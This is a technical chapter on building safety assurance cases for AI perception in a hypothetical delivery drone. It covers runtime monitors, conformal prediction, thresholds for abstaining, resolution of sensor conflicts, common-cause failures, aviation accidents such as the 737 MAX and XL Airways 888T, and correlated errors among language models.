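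Developers can measure shared errors in an ensemble using "average wrong agreement", which *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines as the share of comparisons in which two members give the same wrong answer. In the paper's example, five networks form ten pairs, so three images give 30 comparisons. Two networks agree on a wrong answer in 12 of these, a rate of 0.4. An assurance case that relies on an ensemble should report this rate for the conditions in which the system will operate, because there is no disagreement between two members to warn of an error they share.

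### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can also check whether an input resembles the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that is in the training images, and an out-of-distribution detector is unlikely to help there because the image is not unusual.

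Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach.
- The image monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training set.
- The internal monitor looked at values in the network's last layer and rejected detections whose values fell outside the range seen in correct training examples.

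The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, and the researchers added damaged copies. The table gives percentages calculated from their results. "Caught" is the share of the network's wrong answers that a monitor rejected, and "false alarms" is the share of the network's right answers it rejected.

| Test images | Network wrong | Image monitor: caught / false alarms | Internal monitor: caught / false alarms |
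|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image monitor rejected right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so its alarms gave little indication of whether the network was wrong. It caught nearly every error in severe fog because it rejected nearly every image. The monitor detects unusual images rather than wrong answers. Rejecting nearly every image in severe fog may still be acceptable if fog is rare and outside the domain.

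The internal monitor was the more selective of the two on undamaged images, but in severe noise it missed 94 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on the network, which the same noise disturbs. Another likely reason is that the monitor examines only the detections the network makes, so it has nothing to check if noise hides the runway completely.

### Conformal prediction sets

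Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and gives a guarantee about the set. Suppose the drone service has 999 past camera positions for which it also knows the true position (an invented figure). It measures the error of each one and sorts the errors by size. If the 900th smallest error is 12 metres, the software draws a circle with a radius of 12 metres around every new position. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, state the guarantee as

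P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the developers accept, here 10 per cent. The guarantee holds for any model, because a poor one simply gets a larger circle. It does require the new case and the 999 calibration cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it falls among the smallest 900 with a probability of 90 per cent.

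Snow over the town would break this assumption. Errors could grow to 80 metres while the circle stayed at 12. Mehrtens and colleagues found the same problem with tissue images. The guarantee held for images like those in the calibration set, but failed for images from two other clinics and when only the mix of healthy and diseased samples changed. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but a drone that encounters snow for the first time in flight has no such images.

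*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows how hard it is to predict how much reliability a classifier will lose when the data change. Lee built eight classifiers for supply-chain records that each gave a set of possible answers. The sets were calibrated on data from February to July 2020 to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time, then tested on later data from the pandemic. The share of sets containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points for one classifier and by 77.1 points for another. Standard tests for a change in the data raised an alarm for all eight, but the strength of the alarm hardly correlated with the size of the fall. Heavy dependence on a single input was a better warning sign, though it worked for one family of models and not for neural networks.

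The guarantee also holds only on average. In a test on skin images, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the sets contained the right answer often enough overall, but too rarely for melanoma, the dangerous case. The drone's 12-metre circle could likewise be reliable over streets but not over the river. Developers can make the sets larger to be safe, but according to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), a guarantee is of little use once the intervals are too wide to inform a decision. If the circle covers half the town, the drone learns only that it has no usable position.

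### Answering only above a threshold

A system can use any of these signals for selective prediction, answering only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstaining. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs, which in the simplest case is the error rate. In work on conformal prediction, "coverage" instead means how often the prediction set contains the truth. A stricter threshold lowers the share of inputs answered and should also lower the error rate.

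How much rejecting unreliable answers lowers the error rate depends on the signal used to detect them. In the runway test, the three monitors together rejected 41 per cent of the undamaged images, and the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The internal monitor alone rejected 11 per cent and brought the error rate down to 18.1 per cent. Adding the other two monitors therefore rejected a further 30 per cent of the images but lowered the error rate by only 0.4 points. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

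A better confidence signal can considerably improve the trade-off between coverage and error. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small language model Qwen-7B answered science questions and then checked its own answers. At a tolerated error rate of 10 per cent, coverage was 46 per cent with the self-check and about 1 per cent with a score based on the average likelihood of the answer's words. But on questions designed to test truthfulness, a score based on total likelihood did better than the self-check, which can give relatively high confidence to wrong answers.

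Developers set the threshold for abstaining using past data, so it can fail when conditions change. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that as images became more damaged, abstaining no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), the thresholds came with a statistical certificate that the error rate would stay below a limit. After a controlled shift in the data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 11 to 30 per cent of runs. Setting a threshold for each group in the data and applying the strictest one reduced this to 0 to 7 per cent of runs. But with an error limit of 10 per cent, coverage (the share of inputs the system answers) fell from 62 to 2 per cent.

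A medical classifier can abstain and leave the case to a doctor, but a drone that abstains is still in the air. Low coverage means the drone spends more of its flights without an answer, so the assurance case needs a minimum for coverage as well as a maximum for the error rate.

### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

The domain monitor in the runway test checked the aircraft's situation instead of the network's answer. Hawkins and colleagues cover this kind of check in Stage 7 of SACE. They accept that no system will recognise the boundary of its domain perfectly, and ask developers to examine four moments: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. The table shows how recognition can fail at each moment. In its examples, the delivery drone is not allowed to fly in fog.

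| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Too late | The sensor averages its readings over 10 seconds, so the drone is 200 metres into the fog before it reacts |
| Too early | The drone abandons deliveries in light haze |
| False alarm | Low sun on the lens looks like fog |
| Miss | Thin fog over a pale roof looks like clear air |
| Status held too briefly | At the ragged edge of a fog bank, the drone turns back and resumes its route every few seconds |
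| Status held too long | The fog clears, but the drone stays in its fallback mode and uses up its battery reserve |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two remedies for rapid switching. The system can treat itself as outside the domain for a minimum period, or it can use hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning stricter than the condition for leaving. For example, a drone might leave its normal mode when the wind reaches 12 km/h and return only after the wind has stayed below 10 km/h for two minutes (the return rule is invented).

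The 12 km/h figure comes from their example of a safety margin. A drone can fly in steady winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but its software uses the simpler and stricter limit of 12 km/h. A margin allows for sensors that are slow, noisy or ageing, but it also rules out some flights that would have been safe.

Sometimes a system cannot measure the boundary and has to use a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose domain sets a maximum rain intensity. The car has no rain gauge, so it uses the sensor that controls the windscreen wipers and treats the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that speed before the rain reaches the limit. The assurance case has to show that this stays true as the sensor ages. If the sensor drifts and triggers late, the margin may disappear without any visible fault.

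The limits of a domain can also depend on one another. A car may be allowed to drive in fog only if it is daytime, visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 mph. Hawkins and colleagues note that tests can only sample such a boundary, so developers may also need simulation and analysis. The training data may not match the domain either. Dario and colleagues found that 36 per cent of a public set of 12,212 runway images fell outside the domain they had defined.

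### What an alarm means

Suppose the drone has an image check, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images. It raises an alarm on 95 per cent of flights where the position is wrong and on 2 per cent of flights where it is right. These figures are invented and much better than those in the runway test. The position is wrong on 1 flight in 1,000, so among 100,000 flights it is wrong on 100 and right on 99,900. The image check raises 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. After an alarm, the chance that the position is wrong is 95 / 2,093, or 4.5 per cent.

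This is below the 10 per cent at which landing becomes safer, so the drone should fly on despite the alarm. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the check caught every wrong position, the chance of error after an alarm would be only 4.8 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help more, and a false alarm rate of 0.85 per cent would bring the chance to 10 per cent. If wrong positions were more common, occurring on 1 flight in 400, the chance after one alarm would be about 11 per cent, and the drone should land.

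The drone could also have a second monitor, the jump check, which looks for changes of position that it could not physically have made. The jump check catches 90 per cent of wrong positions and gives false alarms on 5 per cent of flights where the position is right. If its errors are independent of the image check's, both monitors raise an alarm, on average, on 85.5 of the 100 flights with a wrong position and on 99.9 of the others. When both raise an alarm, the chance that the position is wrong is therefore 85.5 / 185.4, or 46 per cent.

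The next table uses the injury probabilities for the drone, 0.001 for an immediate landing and 0.01 for flying on with a wrong position.

| Rule | Immediate landings per 100,000 flights | Flights that continue with a wrong position | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never land | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Land if the image check raises an alarm | 2,093 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Land if both checks raise an alarm | 185 | 14.5 | 0.33 |

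Landing on the image check's alarm alone would injure twice as many people as having no monitor, even though the check catches 95 per cent of wrong positions. Requiring both alarms before landing lets more wrong positions through but avoids over 1,800 unnecessary landings. If there were a safer fallback than landing immediately, a single alarm might be enough to justify using it.

All of this assumes that the two checks fail independently. Low sun could make the image unfamiliar and also make the estimated position jitter while still roughly right. Suppose the jump check raises a false alarm on half of the flights where the image check does, instead of on 5 per cent of them. Both checks then raise an alarm on 85.5 flights with a wrong position and 999 with a right one, so the chance that the position is wrong when both raise an alarm falls from 46 to 8 per cent. Landing on two alarms would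 cause about 1.2 injuries per 100,000 flights, slightly more than never landing at all.

Shared misses instead leave more wrong positions undetected. If the checks are independent, both miss only one wrong position in 200, or 0.5 per 100,000 flights. If the jump check misses every error that the image check misses, the figure is 5 per 100,000, so ten times as many drones would fly on with a wrong position and no warning. Two alarms would still mean about a 47 per cent chance of a wrong position, so the alarms would look as trustworthy as before.

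### Claims about the monitor

Under SACE's argument pattern, developers must justify how the system interprets the boundary, identify the hazardous ways recognition could fail, and show that they have dealt with each one. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that checks the AI component's answers. For the drone, the assurance case would need at least these claims, each with its own evidence. The 50-metre and 5-second limits are invented.

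| Question | Claim for the drone | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| What does it detect? | The monitors detect position errors of more than 50 metres | An error that grows by 1 metre per second never produces an impossible jump |
| How fast? | The alarm comes within 5 seconds, while the drone flies 100 metres | The software waits for several bad images in a row |
| How often is it wrong? | The image check catches 95% of wrong positions, with false alarms on 2% of other flights | The testers flew only in clear weather |
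| Why does it not share the AI component's blind spots? | The monitors use information that the positioning software does not depend on | The developers built both from the same images |

The claim about speed depends on how much time the system has. In Tempe, the car had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact, so a monitor that needed three seconds of video would have been useless, however accurate it was.

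The error rates are hard to establish because wrong positions are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the image check catches at least 95 per cent of them, the service would need 59 wrong positions without a miss. If one flight in 1,000 gives a wrong position, that takes about 59,000 flights. Showing that both checks miss the same wrong position no more than once in 200 would take about 600 wrong positions without a joint miss, or 600,000 flights. If each of the 40 drones made ten flights a day, this would take about four years. The service will have to create most of the wrong positions deliberately, and then argue that they resemble real ones.

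Test results alone cannot show whether a monitor shares the component's blind spots, because the tests may leave out conditions that affect both. The assurance case also needs to explain, from how the monitor works, why it would not share them. The internal monitor in the runway test depended on the network it was checking, and noise disabled both. The image monitor was independent of the network, but it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. Dario and colleagues recommend using the image monitor first, to remove clearly abnormal images, and then the internal monitor. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a method that compares the detector with a separate, general-purpose vision model. This can reveal failures in which the detector's internal values look normal, but the assurance case would still have to show that the two models do not fail on the same images.

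A monitor that checks only the component and its input cannot detect some errors. If the drone's position estimate drifts by 1 metre per second, the image check passes because the streets below look ordinary, and the jump check passes because the estimate never shows an impossible movement. After five minutes the drone is 300 metres off its route. To detect the drift, the drone needs a second source of position to compare with the first.

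## Arguing safety when inputs conflict

If the drone's camera-based position drifts by 1 metre per second, it will eventually conflict with the position from a working satellite receiver. Normal errors make any two sources differ a little, so the software needs a rule for when a difference counts as a conflict. Suppose the errors along the route have a standard deviation of 5 metres for the satellite position and 10 metres for the camera position. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11 metres. With a limit of three standard deviations, or 34 metres, the software would detect the drift after about half a minute.

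Normal errors exceed that limit in about 0.27 per cent of comparisons. A drone that compares its sources once a second would therefore record about 1.6 false conflicts in a 10-minute flight. Developers can require a difference to last three seconds before it counts as a conflict. This removes most false conflicts, but the drone flies 60 metres in that time. Some harmless errors last longer than three seconds, for example when the drone flies past a tall building that reflects satellite signals.

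A conflict between sources does not show which one is wrong, and both may be. People can also mistake which measurement is in conflict. ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, describes an Airbus A320 crew who received an alert that their air data disagreed. The airspeeds had disagreed, but they matched again before the crew turned to the procedure. The crew concluded that the fault was in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The procedure linked that fault to false stall warnings, so the crew disregarded a genuine stall warning on the approach.

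If the drone's satellite receiver and camera are wrong equally often, following either one when they conflict gives about a 50 per cent chance of a wrong position. Landing at once becomes safer than flying on when that chance reaches 10 per cent, so the drone is safer landing.

### Six ways to respond

| Response | In the drone | Defensible when |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Use the middle one of three positions | There are at least three sources, and few causes could affect most of them together |
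| Weight by stated uncertainty | Average the positions, counting the more precise one more | The difference is within normal error |
| Follow a designated source | Use the satellite position and ignore the camera | That source is far more reliable in the conditions of the conflict |
| Act on the most hazardous reading | Believe the lower of two battery gauges | Only one direction of error is dangerous, and a needless precaution costs little |
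| Carry several hypotheses forward | Plan for both positions until new evidence rules one out | Some action is safe under every hypothesis, and there is time to wait |
| Declare no answer | Stop using the position and start the fallback | The system can do without the answer for long enough |

Weighting works well for small differences. The usual formula weights each source by one over the square of its standard deviation, so the satellite position counts four times as much as the camera's. If they differ by 10 metres, the combined position is 2 metres from the satellite's and has a standard deviation of 4.5 metres, lower than for either source alone. If they differ by 400 metres, the formula puts the drone 80 metres from the satellite position, at a point that neither source supports, and still gives a standard deviation of 4.5 metres. That figure does not depend on the size of the disagreement,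 so the software has to check for a conflict before it averages.

Following a designated source when inputs conflict is justified only if that source is much more reliable than the other. Suppose a drone's satellite position is wrong on 1 flight in 1,000 and its camera position on 1 in 100, independently. In 100,000 flights, about 1,099 will have a conflict, and the satellite position will be wrong on 100 of those, or 9 per cent. That is just about low enough to justify flying on by satellite. But these rates are averages over all flights. For a conflict between tall buildings, where satellite reception is poor, the argument needs the error rates for that setting.

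Acting on the most hazardous reading makes sense for the battery, because landing early on a false low reading only means a missed delivery. In a car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, the false alarms of all the sensors add up, and each needless stop risks a collision from behind. The rule doesn't help if errors in both directions are dangerous.

If the drone keeps both hypotheses open, it needs evidence from a source other than the two that disagree. Suppose the satellite places it over the river and the camera over the railway station, with equal odds. A laser height sensor finds a flat surface below, which is nine times as likely over water as over a station. The odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the river, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that the drone is not over it, exactly the break-even point for landing. A second independent clue of the same strength would cut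 that chance to about 1 per cent. If each clue takes 20 seconds to collect, the drone has meanwhile flown 800 metres, so it also needs a route that is safe from both possible starting points.

Declaring no answer is easiest to defend when the system can do without the function. If the system needs the function, somebody or something else has to take over at once. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after the airspeed readings conflicted, and the crew lost control.

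### How many sources are enough

With a third source, the software can take the median, which stays within the range of the two correct sources no matter how wrong the other one is.

A vote among computers needs more care because they must all start from the same readings. A failing sensor may send a marginal voltage that one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out what agreement takes under such faults. In the paper, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who tells different people different things. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

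Three generals cannot always agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, and lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal and a loyal commander must be obeyed. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who was ordered to retreat has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

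A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant compares his own order with what the other two report and takes the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two values form the majority. If the commander lies, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three values and so reach the same decision. In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, or four for one traitor and seven for two. With the method of Lamport and colleagues, the number of messages per order grows from 9 for four generals to 156 for seven.

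The limit applies to unsigned messages, which a traitor can alter when passing them on. If every message carries a signature that nobody else can forge, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors. A simple numerical code can serve as the signature against random faults, but designers need cryptography against an intelligent opponent.

In the terms of the Byzantine generals problem, a drone's sensor is the commander and its computers are the lieutenants. One sensor and three computers are enough to tolerate one faulty part if the computers compare what they received before calculating. Lamport and colleagues point out that this only ensures that the computers use the same value, which may be meaningless if the sensor is faulty. A drone with three computers and one satellite receiver therefore still has only one source of position.

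### Failures that sources share

Suppose the drone takes a majority vote among satellite, camera and inertial positions, and each is wrong on 1 flight in 1,000. If the errors are independent, any given pair is wrong together on 1 flight in a million. There are three pairs, so at least two positions are wrong on about 3 flights in a million. This overestimates how often the vote returns a wrong position, because two unrelated errors would seldom give the same wrong position, and the software would usually receive three different positions instead.

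Now suppose that a tenth of each source's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once. The chance of a wrong majority becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + 3 × (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 flight in 10,000. The shared failures account for nearly all of it. The table gives the number of flights per million on which most of the sources are wrong.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Three sources | Five sources |
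|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 102 | 100 |

At 400 flights a day across the fleet, a rate of 3 in a million means one such flight in a little over two years, and 102 in a million means one about every 25 days. At a 10 per cent share, adding two sources makes almost no difference, but cutting the share to 1 per cent makes wrong majorities eight times rarer.

The share is also the hardest number to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 per cent, the service would need to observe about 300 failures, none of them shared. Three sources with these error rates produce that many failures in about 100,000 flights, or eight months of operation, and the result would apply only to the weather and equipment of those months.

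How the sources work can show sooner whether they are independent. Inertial positions drift over time, so designers usually correct them from another source. If the satellite receiver supplies the corrections, the inertial position gradually takes on the satellite error and then agrees with it in the vote. The drone then has only two independent sources, and the satellite receiver is counted twice.

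### One sensor out of two: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Java, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, describes the crash in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. On this flight it used the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew could no longer hold it up.

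Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a category that does not require a fault tree, the analysis that works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The rating relied partly on simulator tests in which MCAS moved the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, although the final design allowed 2.5 degrees at low speed. The tests did not include repeated activations or a false sensor reading. Boeing had separately analysed how the failure of both angle-of-attack sensors would affect the speed and altitude displays. It treated the two failures as independent and found the combination too improbable to matter, but the failure of one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

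It is less clear whether the sensor failed too often for the design to be acceptable. KNKT thinks the failure should have been classed as "hazardous", which requires it to occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. KNKT estimated the rate on the MAX at 1 in a million, based on one failure in about 500,000 flight hours with two sensors per aircraft. That would be ten times the limit, but a single event is weak evidence for a rate. Boeing's records for all 737s listed 25 stall-warning activations around take-off in 17 years, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, over more than 240 million flight hours, or about 1 in 10 million. The stronger objection is that one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS at all, and KNKT concluded that MCAS "was not a fail-safe design".

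The aircraft should have alerted the crew when its two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the error after the aircraft entered service, judged it was not a safety issue and planned to fix it in a later update. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault. MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they found the switches that stopped it. Afterwards the captain reported conflicting speeds and altitudes, and the engineer followed the procedures for those, which did not include a test of the sensor's readings. KNKT believes the alert would have led the engineer to that test.

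A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, in Ethiopia. In its review of the aircraft, FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as safety issue number one. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than a threshold. Treating such a conflict as having no reliable answer is defensible because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The changes also include a working disagreement alert, according to FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

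### Two sensors that agreed: flight 888T

Comparing sensors does not help if the faulty ones give the same reading. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany, flight 888T, crashed off Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. David and Sartorius (2011), in *Hands across the sea*, describe the inquiry by their agency, the French accident investigation bureau BEA. Three days before the crash, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise, and both stuck at the same value.

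The crew were checking the aircraft before it went back to its owner, Air New Zealand. At about 4,000 feet they slowed down to demonstrate the automatic protection against a high angle of attack and waited for it to act, but the frozen sensors had disabled it. The third sensor still worked and set off a stall warning. The captain reacted to it but then lost control. The pilots' lack of training for this kind of flight and their decision to improvise the check at low altitude also contributed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA report, they did not know that ice had blocked the sensors.

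When two of three sensors stick at the same value, a majority vote makes the working one look faulty. A calculation that assumes the three sensors fail independently does not apply, because a single rinse disabled two of them.

In a later incident over Spain, frozen sensors had the opposite effect. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* describes an Airbus flying to Munich with two angle-of-attack sensors stuck at about 4.5 degrees. The stall protection limit at the aircraft's speed was 4.2 degrees, so the protection lowered the nose in normal flight. The crew landed safely. An angle-of-attack reading that is too low can therefore remove a protection, and one that is too high can trigger it in normal flight. A rule to act on the most hazardous reading would not have helped in this incident.

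Checking a sensor's readings against the aircraft's motion can expose a frozen sensor. The angle of attack changes whenever the aircraft changes speed or pitch, so a reading that stays constant through such changes is suspect even if another sensor agrees with it. A US Department of Transportation rule required new flight-control computers for some A320-family aircraft, with better monitoring for blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. A later rule, prompted by reports of multiple blockages, extended a software upgrade to the whole family.

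### Cameras, lidar and maps

The reliability of learned perception also varies with what the sensors are looking at. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran two object detectors over the same driving scenes, one using only cameras and the other only lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The table gives the percentage of 187,544 labelled objects that each detector found. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share that both would have missed if their misses were independent within each band of distance.

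| Distance | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 47.9 |

In every distance band, the two detectors missed the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent. The ratio of actual to expected shared misses is largest within 10 metres, where a car has the least time to react. Small or partly hidden objects probably explain some of this, since both detectors struggle with them. The figures count misses on single frames, so they overstate how often a car that has an object in view for several seconds would miss it altogether.

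Which sensor to trust depends on the type of object. When only one detector found a real traffic cone, it was the camera in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for trucks. Distance, direction and the number of laser points also matter. Cao and colleagues derived rules from these patterns, such as trusting the camera for cones and pedestrians with fewer than five laser points. That rule was right in only 54 to 67 per cent of cases, so they recommend treating it as a mild preference rather than using it to switch between sensors.

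The problem is harder when a car's lidar and camera disagree, because there may be no object at all. Either the lidar has missed a real pedestrian or the camera has reported one who is not there, and the safe response to the first is wrong for the second. The study counts missed objects but not false detections, and it leaves out weather and lighting. A rule for choosing between sensors would need evidence on all of these.

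Most systems combine camera and lidar inside a neural network whose learned weights nobody can check directly. Cao and colleagues instead calculated a reliability score for each sensor at each place around the car and added these scores to four existing systems. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points in one system but by a statistically insignificant 0.1 in the most accurate one. For an assurance case, the greater benefit is that a reviewer can look up how reliable the lidar should be 40 metres behind the car and test that value.

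A stored map is a different kind of source because it is accurate only until somebody changes the road. If the map shows an open lane and the camera shows cones across it, the cones are probably new. If the map shows a stop sign and the camera does not, a truck may be hiding the sign. It is reasonable for a car to treat a hazard as real if either source shows it, though this causes some needless stops. The rule does not help when both sources miss the hazard. If the camera fails to recognise the cones, both sources show an open lane, and Waymo's recall notice gave this as one possible explanation for its cars entering construction zones.

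### Models that make the same mistakes

A developer could add a second vision network from another supplier and let the two check each other, but evidence from language models suggests that both may make the same mistakes, especially if the suppliers trained on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two mediocre models with two good ones may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to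 detect by comparison.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of them, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so the majority vote could still miss the right answer.

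Averaging numbers runs into the same limit. If N models have errors of standard deviation σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If 15 models make independent errors, their average has a standard deviation of 0.26σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single model's error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found correlations of about 0.65 between their errors, or 0.83 if extreme cases count in full. At 0.65, the average of 15 models has a standard deviation of 0.82σ, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.81σ. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models seem to err together, but removing the suspect questions changed the shared errors by only about 5 per cent.

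The effect also appears outside language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the combined COVID-19 forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was 34 per cent more accurate than a simple baseline but would have been 97 per cent more accurate if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. None of these studies measured vision networks, so the drone service would have to measure how often its own two networks give the same wrong position.

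### Claims about conflicts

An assurance case for the drone needs four claims about conflicts. One is that the system detects any conflict above a stated size within a stated time. To test this, the service can replay recorded flights, shift one source by 50 metres and count how often the software notices within 5 seconds. The evidence has to come from the software installed on the drone, because Boeing's certified design included a disagreement alert that many delivered aircraft did not have. The evidence should also cover what reaches the technicians after the flight.

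The case should also claim that no source can cause a hazardous action by itself. Reviewers can check this by tracing each action, such as an immediate landing, back to all the inputs that could trigger it. Exceptions arise when the system follows a designated source after a conflict, or when its inertial position depends on satellite corrections. The case has to list and justify every such exception.

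A third claim is that the developers have searched for shared causes. The search has to cover power supplies, software libraries, training data, weather, maintenance and deliberate deception as well as the sensors. On flight 888T the shared cause was a cleaning job, which a wiring diagram would not show. Nobody can prove that the list is complete, so the claim should state how the developers searched and what share of common failures the calculation still assumes. A reviewer can then see how far the result depends on that share.

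The last claim is that the system's behaviour stays within limits while a conflict lasts. The original MCAS could move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time, but it could activate again after the pilots responded, and KNKT found that two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the nose-down limit. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, the redesigned function activates only once and never moves the tail further than the pilot can counteract with the control column. For the drone, the rule might be to slow to 5 metres per second and start the fallback after 30 seconds, within 150 metres of where the conflict began. But if the timer restarted with each conflict, a conflict that cleared and returned every 25 seconds would never trigger the fallback, so the limit has to apply to the total time in conflict on each flight.

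## Arguing safety when inputs may be compromised

A conflict between the drone's sensors that clears and returns every 25 seconds is unlikely to occur by chance, but someone who knew about the 30-second limit could cause one deliberately. The drone's figures so far are based on wrong positions being accidental. Accidental errors occur at a fairly steady rate, usually affect one drone at a time, and are not aimed at weak points in the design. The assurance case cannot assume any of this if a person may be causing the errors.

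### Faults and attacks

| | Accidental fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | At a rate that testers can estimate from past flights | When somebody has a reason and the equipment |
| Which sources are wrong | Seldom several at once, unless they share a cause | All those the attacker can reach, with matching errors |
| How large the error is | Any size | Often just too small to raise an alarm |
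| What follows | Technicians repair the fault | The attacker repeats what worked, perhaps on all 40 drones |

The earlier figure of about 3 wrong majorities per million flights does not apply when an attacker can give two of the three sources the same error. The vote then returns the false position every time, and the correct source looks faulty, as the working sensor did on flight 888T.

Even a low rate of attacks can reverse a decision based on measured error rates. The drone could follow its satellite receiver over its camera when the two disagreed because the satellite position was wrong in only 9 per cent of those conflicts, just under the 10 per cent limit. The table adds flights on which someone spoofs the satellite signal while the camera is right.

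| Attacked flights per 100,000 | Flights with a conflict | Satellite position wrong | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,099 | 100 | 9% |
| 11 | 1,110 | 111 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,199 | 200 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2,099 | 1,100 | 52% |

If 11 in 100,000 flights are attacked, following the satellite is no longer justified, and one transmitter over a busy town could be used to attack 11 flights in a minute. The service can't rule out such a rate from its records. By the usual rule of thumb, 27,000 flights without an attack, which the fleet completes in about ten weeks, would put the rate below 11 in 100,000. But the rule assumes that future flights will resemble past ones, and ten weeks without an attack don't show that attacks will stay rare.

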